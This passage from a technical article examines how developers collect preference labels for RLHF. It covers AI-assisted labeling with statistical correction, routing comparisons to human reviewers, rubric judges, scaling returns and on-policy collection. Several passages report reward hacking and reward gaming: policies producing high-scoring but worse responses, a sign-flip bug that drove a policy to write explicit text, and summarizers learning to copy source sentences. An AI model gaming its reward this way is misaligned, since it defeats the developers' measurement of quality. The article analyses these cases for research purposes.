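$$\frac{0.25}{N} + \frac{1-a}{n}$$

With 10,000 AI labels, 500 human labels and 90% agreement, the squared standard error is 0.000025 + 0.0002, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Human labels alone have a squared standard error of 0.25 divided by their number, so it would take about 1,100 of them to do as well. At 75% agreement, the second term alone is 0.0005, the same as for 500 human labels without AI, so the AI labels add a little noise and no benefit.

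A developer can avoid the loss by multiplying every AI label in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, a refinement known as PPI++. The best weight is lower when agreement is lower. On a balanced question, it is $(2a-1)/(1+n/N)$. With 500 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, this gives 0.76 at 90% agreement and 0.48 at 75%. The table shows how many human labels alone would match this combination.

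| Agreement between AI and human labels | AI labels at full weight | AI labels at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 520 |
| 75% | 480 | 660 |
| 84% | 720 | 890 |
| 90% | 1,110 | 1,280 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 2,190 |

Buying more AI labels hardly changes these numbers. Even with unlimited AI labels, 500 human labels at 90% agreement would be worth only 1,250 at full weight, because the remaining error comes from the small human sample.

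Noise in the human labels also limits the savings. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about as often as they would if each were right 84% of the time. A model that was always right would then match them on only 84% of comparisons, and adding its labels would make 500 human labels as useful as about 890. An audit of this kind is therefore unlikely to halve the number of human labels needed to measure everyday preferences. The savings are larger where evaluators are more reliable.

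### Keeping the model's probabilities

A plain AI label doesn't show how confident the model was. Suppose a model agrees with human labels 75% of the time overall, with 95% agreement on half the comparisons and 55% on the other half, and its stated probabilities reflect this. If the developer uses those probabilities in the formula instead of ones and zeros, 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 820 human labels would alone, compared with 660 for plain AI labels at their best weight.

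*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this with three current models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. One task, for example, was to estimate how the share of hate speech differs between platforms. With the simple correction, using probabilities reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3–21%. A more elaborate correction learns from the human sample how to predict a human label from the AI's output. With that correction, using probabilities reduced the error by at most 4%. At small budgets, this still saved 6–12% of the human labels on news and protests, and between about zero and 6% on hate speech.

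Their hate speech results also show that giving AI labels full weight can increase error. With 300 human-labeled comments and no AI labels, the typical error was 5.2 points. Adding plain AI labels at full weight raised it to between 5.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model, while the learned correction lowered it to less than 4.9.

For the protest reports, the AI labels were more accurate without any correction. With only 450 human labels, the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. This favors AI labels, but a developer needs some human labels to find out whether its own case is similar.

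### Sending doubtful comparisons to people

When AI labels are mostly right, auditors spend most of their time confirming correct labels. A router instead predicts which comparisons the model labeled wrongly and sends those to people.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) used one model to label every item and a second, the critic, to estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the labels the critic rated most likely to be wrong. They set the number of reviews equal to the AI's expected number of errors, which a developer can estimate from a small human-labeled set. On 50,000 photographs, GPT-4o labeled 88.5% correctly, so people reviewed 11.5%. Across six image and text datasets, people reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items. Models trained on the mix of AI and human labels came within 1.7 percentage points of models trained only on human labels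 on five datasets, and within 3.3 on the sixth.

This budget would be enough to fix every error if the critic were perfect. On 940 yes/no questions about medical scans, GPT-4o made about 283 errors, and people reviewed 283 items. When GPT-4o served as its own critic, the review caught 160 of the errors, compared with 85 for a random selection. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend setting the budget somewhat above the error rate. An extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap on four of the six datasets.

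If the rule were applied to preference data, and an AI labeler disagreed with people on 22% of comparisons, as PaLM 2 L did on summaries, the illustrative team of forty could cover about 33,000 comparisons a week instead of 7,200. Adding a buffer of ten percentage points to the 22% would reduce that to 22,500.

But the rule assumes that reviewers are right, and Lin and colleagues tested it only on classification, where each item has a correct label. If the reviewers of the medical questions had been right only 84% of the time, they would have fixed about 134 of the 160 errors but made about 20 correct labels wrong, for a net gain of about 115. Some of the 22% disagreement on summaries is also human error, which the rule would treat as AI error.

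Developers can apply the correction formula to training as well as to averages, by correcting the loss on each item. If people review an item with probability $\pi$, its human-minus-AI difference is multiplied by $1/\pi$ to account for similar items that nobody reviewed. When Lin and colleagues did this with a small review budget on photographs of 196 car models, a few reviewed items received very large weights, and accuracy fell from 88% to 12%. Reviewing the items that the critic flagged as most suspicious, and giving each a weight of one, kept accuracy at 86%. However, nobody reviews the items the critic doesn't flag under this rule, so any errors it misses stay uncorrected.

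*DeDPO* (2026) applied a related correction to direct preference optimization for image generators. Its models matched or beat ones trained entirely on human labels.

### Routing preference comparisons

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a router for preference data. A general-purpose model labels every comparison from broad instructions, and a reward model trains on these labels. The method then uses the pattern of the reward model's scores on its own training data to find labels that are probably wrong. People correct those labels, and the cycle repeats. The method matched the quality of full human labeling while avoiding most of the work.

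Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied comparisons on which people with different profiles want different answers. As in Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), which learns to route each comparison to a person or a model, human and AI labels together train the policy. A small model first estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that a given person prefers response A. Three stronger models make their own estimates, which average $\mu$. The expected error of the small model's label is then

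$$s = \mu(1-\hat{p})^2 + (1-\mu)\hat{p}^2$$

If the small model gives 0.9 and the others also average 0.9, $s$ is 0.09. If the others average 0.3, $s$ is 0.57. If the small model is undecided, at 0.5, $s$ is 0.25 whatever the others average. The router therefore gives higher priority to comparisons where the small model is confident but differs from the other models than to those where it is unsure. It can also give higher priority to people whose preferences the AI labels currently predict badly, or to a group the developer has chosen.

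With human labels on 20% of comparisons, Ding and colleagues' policy recovered 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels alone. But it predicted preferences only 0.3 to 0.5 points better than a policy using an older selection method, which recovered 50–59% of the gap. The whole gap must therefore have been only one or two points, so AI labels alone were nearly as good as the true labels on this measure.

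The setting was also artificial because it used synthetic preferences and dataset labels instead of live evaluators. When 13 people ranked the policies' free responses, the 20% policy had about the same average rank as the fully labeled one, but the fully labeled policy came first more often (38% of the time versus 27%).

A router can also choose between cheap and expensive models before turning to people. *HyPAC* (2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, and keeps the overall error rate below a limit that the developer sets. It counts human labels as correct, so for comparisons on which people often disagree, it mainly guarantees agreement with the particular people who answered.

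### Criteria that people write and models apply

Experts can also write a rubric and leave the judging to a model. For a question about a drug, a doctor might give five points for stating the right maximum dose, three for asking about kidney disease and two for saying when to seek help. The model checks each response against each item. A response that meets the first and last items gets seven points, and one that meets the last two gets five, so the first response is preferred. The doctor can check a few of the model's judgments and see which items it got wrong, which is harder when the model gives only an overall preference.

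The same criteria work for every response to a prompt, so a model can also use them to score responses directly during training, without a reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tried this with a brief instruction to rate each summary from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model built on the same AI labeler's labels.

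General instructions seem to help much less than criteria for a particular prompt. In the same study, giving the model detailed rating instructions instead of a short question raised agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and by less than a point on harmlessness, and slightly lowered it on helpfulness. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models drafted separate guidelines for each comparison, and people edited those in the verified set. These guidelines were part of the notes that increased the benefit of human checking from 0.4 to 1.1 points.

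Written criteria don't always beat learned preferences. On a test of whether responses follow precise instructions, Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 66%, while the better of two much larger models that apply rubrics scored 54%. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that judges with fixed criteria can't adapt them during an assessment. If a doctor writing the criteria forgets to list a dangerous drug interaction, a response that omits it loses no points. Criteria work better for professional questions, where experts can say in advance what matters, than for jokes or poems.

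### Biases that AI labels share

Evaluators' careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but a model makes the same mistake every time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the order of responses among the systematic errors of AI judges. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executives' decisions, found the familiar biases the first time it tried a frontier model as a judge. If a judge favors long answers, a million of its labels will teach the reward model to favor them too. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. In the 2023 study, averaging several of PaLM 2's explanations lowered its agreement with people.

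Developers can cheaply remove some biases from AI labels by swapping the order of responses or combining judges from different companies. People have biases too, including a taste for longer summaries, so a fair comparison treats both sources as imperfect. The correction formula removes the average difference between AI and human labels but, as Wang and Li point out, it can't remove errors that the human labels share. A developer worried about a bias common to both sources would do better to buy a few very careful human labels than many ordinary ones.

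### Errors in rare prompts

An AI labeler can be accurate overall but poor on an unusual kind of prompt. Suppose it agrees with people on 90% of comparisons, but only 60% in a category that makes up 5% of prompts. A random audit of 500 comparisons would include about 25 from that category, so the estimate of agreement there would have a standard error of about 10 points. The overall win rate would still be correct after the adjustment, but two in five of the labels used to train the reward model on that category would be wrong.

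Drawing the audit by stratum solves the measurement problem, because the developer can check 100 comparisons from the rare category. If agreement is low, the developer can send the whole category to people, which is affordable at 5% of prompts. The evidence on routers is also fairly reassuring. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on two datasets whose largest category was 27 and 100 times the size of the smallest, and the final models came within 1.4 and 2.0 points, respectively, of models trained on human labels. Ding and colleagues found that human labels on 20% of comparisons raised the quality of the training labels for the worst-served tenth of people from about 77% to 87%. Both routers still rely on models to detect mistakes, so they could miss mistakes on a subject that every model misunderstands.

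### Who checks the AI evaluator

If one model labels the data, a similar model criticizes the labels and a third tests the finished policy, all three may miss the same errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments. Every agent and judge came from one model family, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 test items after being calibrated against human scores on the other 15. High agreement in such a setup partly measures how well related models agree with each other.

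Using another company's model as the critic helps somewhat, and Lin and colleagues usually got their best results that way. But only people can independently check whether AI labels match what people want. The most practical arrangement combines a router with a random audit. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), on reading clinical trial documents, sent experts the items on which an AI adjudicator had low confidence, plus a random sample to check the adjudicator itself. The random sample is the only way to find mistakes that no model flagged.

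The audit needs to be repeated because every update changes the responses that the policy produces next, as Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*. Errors in the feedback can therefore affect later rounds of training. A fresh audit of 500 comparisons would take up about 7% of the 7,200 that the illustrative team can finish in a week, so the team could repeat it weekly. In medicine, law and employment, where a model's mistakes can seriously harm people, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends treating trained human experts as the standard. People should label a much larger share of the comparisons in those fields.

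## Do more human labels still improve the model?

Hiring evaluators, managing queues and adding AI labels can all get more labels from a budget, but they are worthwhile only if extra labels still improve the model. If extra labels don't help, something other than evaluator capacity is limiting the model.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta bought 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches for the chat version of the model. The illustrative team of forty would need about two and a half years to label that many, at one label per comparison. Evaluators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better their choice was. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, because Meta kept adding evaluators and they got faster with practice.

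Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on an increasing number of labels. Accuracy rose with more data and had not leveled off after the last batch, which they took as a sign that more labels would help. They plotted accuracy for each batch but tabulated it only for the final models. The final helpfulness model matched evaluators' choices on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, and the final safety model matched them on 64.5% of safety comparisons.

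Other things changed from week to week along with the number of labels. Meta collected new comparisons on the latest versions of the policy, evaluators gained experience, and Meta asked them to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The rising curve is therefore good evidence that the whole collection program was still improving the model, but weaker evidence that more labels of the same kind would have done the same.

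Evaluators also found it harder to choose between responses as the policy improved. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share they rated "significantly better" fell. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model matched evaluators at each rating. The last column gives $1 - H(p)$ from the first section, where $p$ is that accuracy. This is a rough minimum for the information in a label, because a better reward model might extract more.

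| Evaluator's rating of the chosen response | Reward model accuracy | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 0.29 bits |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.09 bits |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.035 bits |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.006 bits |

By this measure, a label on a clear pair was worth about 46 labels on near-ties.

### Why each extra label teaches less

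The formula explains one way that returns fall. The same evaluator can be right 85% of the time on clear pairs but only 55% on near-ties, which cuts the information in each label about 50-fold. When the two scores are close, the information in a label is approximately

$$0.18\,(r_A - r_B)^2 \text{ bits}$$

so halving the gap between the responses leaves a quarter of the information. Suppose that 70% of an early batch consists of clear pairs at 0.85 and the rest of near-ties at 0.55. The illustrative team's 10,800 weekly labels then supply at most about 2,970 bits. If improvement in the policy reverses the proportions, they supply about 1,320, and the team would need 2.25 times as many labels to make up the difference.

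Some of this lost information doesn't matter much, because preferring the slightly worse of two responses does little harm. Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the policy. But a good policy still has to learn small differences, and the reward model eventually predicts the clear pairs correctly without more labels, so they become less informative. A developer can keep some contrast in the data by pairing responses from different models, as Meta did.

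Returns fall even when every label is right. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a selection problem. Suppose the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Labels on $M$ comparisons reveal something about at most $2M$ responses, and the policy can do no better than give the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which grows very slowly. They prove that the policy's gain over its starting point is at most

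$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. $K$ measures how far training has moved the policy from the starting model, using the same log ratio as the drift penalty in the first section.

To test the prediction, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people and labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A curve based on $\ln M$ fit about as well as the square root, so the exact shape is uncertain. The same pattern appeared when random errors changed a third of the simulated evaluator's labels.

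On the fitted curve, about 10,000 labels are enough to get half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels. Doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 would add another 9% of that improvement and cost $390,000, at the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for an ordinary preference sample.

The benefit of adding real labels may shrink more slowly than it did in this experiment. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest only 1,000. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt covers 300 times as many prompts with the same number of labels. On the other hand, a simulated evaluator applies one fixed standard, which real evaluators don't.

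The curve also shows how Meta's optimism can be compatible with falling returns. If Llama 2 had followed it, nearly three quarters of the improvement after the first batch would have come in the first seven weeks, from only 20% of the labels. The line would still have been rising in week 14 because each new batch was so large. So an upward slope at the end of a plot doesn't show that the next label is worth its price.

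Some judging tasks need very few examples. *CDRRM* (2026), which trains models to judge responses against written criteria, is an extreme case. Its judge improved as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 3,000, then stayed level up to 20,000. The number of labels needed also depends on the training method. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) projects a 1,000-fold reduction in labels from a method covered in a later section.

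### More training prompts with the same labels

Much of the evidence for weak returns comes from experiments that added policy-training prompts, which need no human labels. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters on a mix of conversation, mathematics and code. In one experiment, they gave the policy over 200,000 prompts, and a reward model scored its responses. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely rose.

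Using more compute in other ways also brought diminishing gains. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five tests. Training with the 32-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 53.5% with four responses per prompt and 53.6% with sixteen. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model, with the average improvement on reasoning tests falling from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

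Hou and colleagues found that a reward model got better at picking a correct solution from several when they trained it on more mathematics questions or on more labeled solutions per question. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions worked better than adding solutions per question, so 55,000 solutions are better drawn from all 11,000 of their questions, with five each, than from an eighth of the questions, with forty each. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they were less noisy than ordinary preference labels.

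The researchers therefore recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. Asghari and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains, but this overstates the finding, since the flat results came from adding prompts and compute.

In a larger experiment of this kind at ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues added five million new prompts to an original one million and got no improvement (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

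The researchers trace the problem partly to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce features that raise its score without improving the response. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant it rated the response as better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and that those with the highest scores showed the worst hacking.

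The policy's responses also became less varied during training, which is a problem for label collection too, because evaluators have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical responses. Reward models without a known correct answer for reference were poor at separating similar responses, much like the Llama 2 reward model on near-ties.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, which are harder for the policy and less open to reward hacking. This raised a 150-billion-parameter model's average on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting the training with mathematics and code added another 0.3 points. When they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts on a smaller model, results got worse.

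The source of the reward affected how long training kept improving scores. On tasks where a program could check the response, scores rose throughout the run. Where a model compared responses with a known correct answer, they rose until about step 2,800. Where the reward came from learned preferences alone, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. An inaccurate reward model is therefore a likely cause of the limit, but the researchers didn't test whether more or better human labels would have changed it.

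Both sets of results fit the formula from Aouad and colleagues. Training for longer increases $K$, the distance from the starting model, without adding labels. Once $K$ exceeds what the labels can support, further training can't raise the true quality of the responses, and may lower it if the reward model is imperfect. So labels may still be in short supply even when adding prompts doesn't improve results.

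### When more data is not better data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the clearest evidence that the quality of preference data can matter more than the quantity. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned public preference pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Adding more cleaned data, however, kept improving results. A model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

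The team also reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the main model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. The information formula explains this, because a label that is wrong 70% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the developer knows which kind it is. When the two kinds are mixed and the developer can't tell them apart, they cancel out. Models produced many of the original labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about paid evaluators.

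A large set of labels can also measure the wrong thing. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting responses with planted errors. On coding, mathematics and knowledge, only the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved on every test. Extra data soon stopped improving the models' predictions of general preferences, as judged by chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4, and sometimes made them worse.

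Differences in taste may explain part of this. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, which chatbot users and GPT-4 often reward. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model generally did better than the next largest, but more training data still did not improve the results. They suspect that the forum's readers have other preferences that conflict with those in the tests.

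In the same experiment, the model quickly learned the easy part of people's preferences. Very early in training, it matched the vote on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level. Nearly all the later improvement was on the second group, where accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

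Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on three existing preference datasets. The model matched chatbot users' choices 63.3% of the time when trained on 7,000 expert-labeled comparisons, 63.2% with 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, and 66.2% with 800,000 from a third. On a test of harmlessness, however, it scored 72.7% with the smallest dataset and 62.9% with the largest. A developer who chose the dataset with the most labels would therefore have got a model that was less accurate on harmlessness, though the datasets differ in much more than size.

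### Costly, too few or too poor

People who call human labels a bottleneck can mean that labels are expensive, that developers have too few of them, or that the labels are too poor to improve the model much. A developer whose labels are expensive should look for cheaper ways to get the same result, one with too few should buy more, and one with poor labels should spend more on each.

| Evidence | What varied | What it supports |
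|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, on professional work | Nothing; they measured time and price | Labels are costly |
| Touvron and colleagues | Number, freshness and difficulty of human labels together | Too few |
| Aouad and colleagues | Number of simulated labels | Too few, with steeply falling returns |
| Hou and colleagues, reward model | Number of labeled math solutions | Too few, especially across different questions |
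| Hou and colleagues, policy | Prompts and computing, with the same labels | None of the three |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts and type of reward | Rewards are inaccurate, from labels that are too few or too poor |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Cleaned or uncleaned data | Too poor |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of forum votes | Too few for finding errors; the wrong kind for general taste |

Hou and colleagues' results on everyday conversation also hint at poor labels. Their larger reward model trained a worse policy than their smaller one, and they suspect the larger model had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

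The evidence favors improving label quality before collecting more labels, at least for common prompts. A developer with tens of thousands of comparisons on everyday requests probably gains much less from each new one than it did early on. For a new language or profession, where it may have only a few hundred comparisons, evaluator capacity could easily be the main limit on improving the model.

One experiment could distinguish between the three claims. A developer would fix one version of the policy, so that freshness doesn't vary, and collect 40,000 comparisons with one ordinary label each. It would also buy careful labels for a random 10,000 of these comparisons from evaluators with more time and access to search tools. It would then train reward models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 ordinary labels, and on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 careful ones.

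All the reward models should be tested on the same set of carefully labelled comparisons. Even a perfect reward model can match ordinary labels only as often as the evaluators are right, so errors in the test labels would make the models seem to stop improving. The test set must also be large. At an accuracy of 63%, the standard error is about one percentage point with 2,000 test comparisons and half a point with 10,000. Finally, the developer would train a policy against each reward model for the same number of steps and have new evaluators compare the policies' responses.

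If reward model accuracy is still climbing at 40,000 ordinary labels and the policies improve with it, the developer had too few labels. If the curve for ordinary labels is flat but the same number of careful labels does better, the ordinary labels were too poor. If both curves climb, the choice depends on price, and the developer should compare the two kinds of label at equal spending. If the reward models improve but the policies don't, the problem is in the reinforcement learning stage, and more or better labels won't fix it.

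Part of this experiment needs no new training labels. A developer can train one reward model on all its existing labels and another on a random half, then compare them. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 300,000 labels to 600,000 adds about 97% as much as going from 150,000 to 300,000. So the accuracy lost by halving the data is a fair estimate of what the developer would gain by buying the same number of labels again.

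## Must labels come from the latest model?

A developer who buys more labels also has to decide when to collect them. Training keeps changing the policy, so labels on its earlier outputs gradually become out of date.

In continuous collection, evaluators judge the newest responses while training runs. This keeps labels on-policy, but training has to wait for evaluators, and the developer has little time to check their work. In batched collection, the developer holds the policy fixed while evaluators label a block of its responses, then trains on that block before gathering the next one. This leaves time for quality checks, but the labels become outdated as training changes the policy.

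### OpenAI's experiment with continuous collection

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, continuing a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and the other two were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. Evaluators working through Scale AI saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best.

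Training ran for 2 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one response and the reward model scored it. Before episode $n$ could begin, the system needed

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before training, $N$ the total number of labels and $N_\pi$ the total number of episodes. With 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, for example, the system needs 47,500 by the halfway point. The first quarter of training uses 21,875 new labels and the last quarter only 3,125.

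Training paused if labels ran short, whereas the 2017 Atari system kept training without them. At 10,800 labels a week, the example team of forty would need about two weeks to produce the labels for the first quarter of training and two days to produce those for the last quarter.

To keep evaluators busy, the system sent out more requests whenever the total fell below $l(n) + 1{,}000$, so about 1,000 requests were always waiting for an answer. This reserve made the labels only slightly less fresh. In the example, training needs the label about 20,000 episodes after the request is sent at the start of the run, and 41,000 episodes after at the halfway point, or 1% and 2% of the run.

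The reward model changed less often, because the system retrained it only 19 times, at even intervals in the number of labels. If it were retrained every 2,500 labels in the example, the first interval would last about 51,000 episodes and the last about 450,000. Even with continuous collection, the reward model would stay unchanged for the last fifth of the policy's training.

For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on labels for the starting model's responses alone.

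| Task | Labels for each policy | Continuous collection preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Ziegler and colleagues give 71% for the Reddit task in their introduction but 64% in their detailed results. Either way, continuous collection seemed to help with summaries but made no clear difference to style.

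The summary results are less certain than their sampling error of about 1.5 points suggests. Each percentage comes from 1,024 prompts, with three evaluators voting on each, but the researchers thought that most of the error came from chance differences between training runs, which they lacked the resources to measure.

Their tests of extra labels suggest that these differences were large. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to the one with 30,000 in 60%. On news, it beat the policy with 30,000 labels in 62% of cases but lost narrowly to the one with 15,000. There is no obvious reason for extra labels to help and then hurt on one task but do the reverse on the other, so swings of ten points are probably noise. Continuous collection led by 14 or 15 points on both summarization tasks. That consistency makes the lead more believable,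 but it is still modest evidence.

The policies also learned to copy whole sentences, which the researchers hadn't wanted. They did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Evaluators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news, but liked the first three sentences of the source text even better.

The instructions penalized inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per task, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Evaluators in a hurry may also have used copying as a shortcut because it is quick to check.

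On Reddit posts, two evaluators picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. An evaluator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Labeling the latest model's responses can't fix a difference like this, because evaluators would apply the same standard to them.

### Why the researchers recommended batches

Continuous collection made poor labeling hard to catch. Scale AI mixed in check questions, all of which used responses from the starting model. These looked like any other question early in training, but as the policy's responses changed, an attentive evaluator could tell which questions were tests. By the time Scale AI identified a poor evaluator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the training run had finished.

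The software was also fragile, because labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran as one system and a bug in any part could break the whole run. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Evaluators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had ended. They suggested giving every evaluator a way to stop a run, like the cord a Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line.

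Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to collect labels in batches in future. They would label responses from the starting model, train a reward model, freeze it while training the policy, then label responses from the new policy and repeat. The reward model could still learn from all the labels collected so far.

Their experiment compared continuous collection with labeling only the starting model's outputs. Both methods used the same rushed system, because the team had expected continuous collection to be crucial. The experiment did not test collecting labels in batches, which would have given fresher labels than the starting model's outputs could and allowed more time for checking than either method did.

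Better checking of batched labels could make up for a lot of staleness. If it raised their accuracy from 72% to 85%, they would carry 2.7 times as much information, so they would have to lose 63% of their value through age before continuous collection became the better choice.

OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to large batches and retrained on all the labels after each one. Its evaluators agreed well with the researchers, but the schedule can't fully explain this, because thorough evaluator training and a choice between two summaries instead of four probably helped too.

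### Weekly updates

Anthropic used a schedule between the two. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had evaluators chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, the team updated the models behind the interface roughly once a week and gathered 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week, which the illustrative team could easily collect. Each update used a new reward model trained on both old and new labels. The team often ran several versions at once to keep the responses varied.

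The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with real evaluators. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. They trained a second policy on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among three sources: the original model, the original model with an early reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16), and the weekly updated policies. Evaluators clearly preferred the second policy.

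This is the best human evidence that labels on newer responses are worth collecting. It doesn't show that weekly updates beat monthly ones, because the mixture also contained better and more varied responses. Bai and colleagues add that their pool of evaluators changed during the project and probably improved.

The newer labels were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched evaluators on 74% of comparisons from the original model but only 67% of those from the updated policies. By the measure in the first section, this is a fall from 0.17 to 0.09 bits per label. Counting bits alone would undervalue the newer labels, though, because the mixture trained the better policy. The newer labels presumably helped by covering the high-quality responses among which the next policy had to choose.

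Weekly batches have since become common. Meta used 14 of them for Llama 2, and the vendor contracts that Lambert describes also deliver weekly. A new batch contains fresh labels only if the developer has given evaluators a newer policy to judge since the last one. Lambert treats on-policy data as important but concedes that the need for it is "not well documented". Li and Yan (2025) say in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still collect their preference data only once.

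Continuous collection is available again from at least one vendor, Rapidata. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* contrasts Rapidata's service with batches that take weeks to come back. Rapidata's *Replace the reward model with real humans* advertises up to 6,000 judgments a minute, enough to collect the 2019 example's 60,000 labels in ten minutes.

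In the code sample in Rapidata's *Online RLHF*, people rank images, and each request expires after 300 seconds. Training doesn't pause for late answers and uses whatever has arrived. This could work well for images that people can judge at a glance. But evaluators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers about a document, so most such comparisons would expire before they were finished. *Online RLHF* is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the labels train a better model.

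### What makes a label go stale

Labels on old responses become less relevant as the policy changes, even though the evaluator's preferences stay the same. No reward model matches people's preferences everywhere, so it is most accurate on the kinds of responses it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on old responses may not produce the best reward model for the current policy.

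They propose reusing the old labels with new weights. A label on responses A and B gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives that response. If training has made A twice as likely and B three times as likely, the label counts six times as much.

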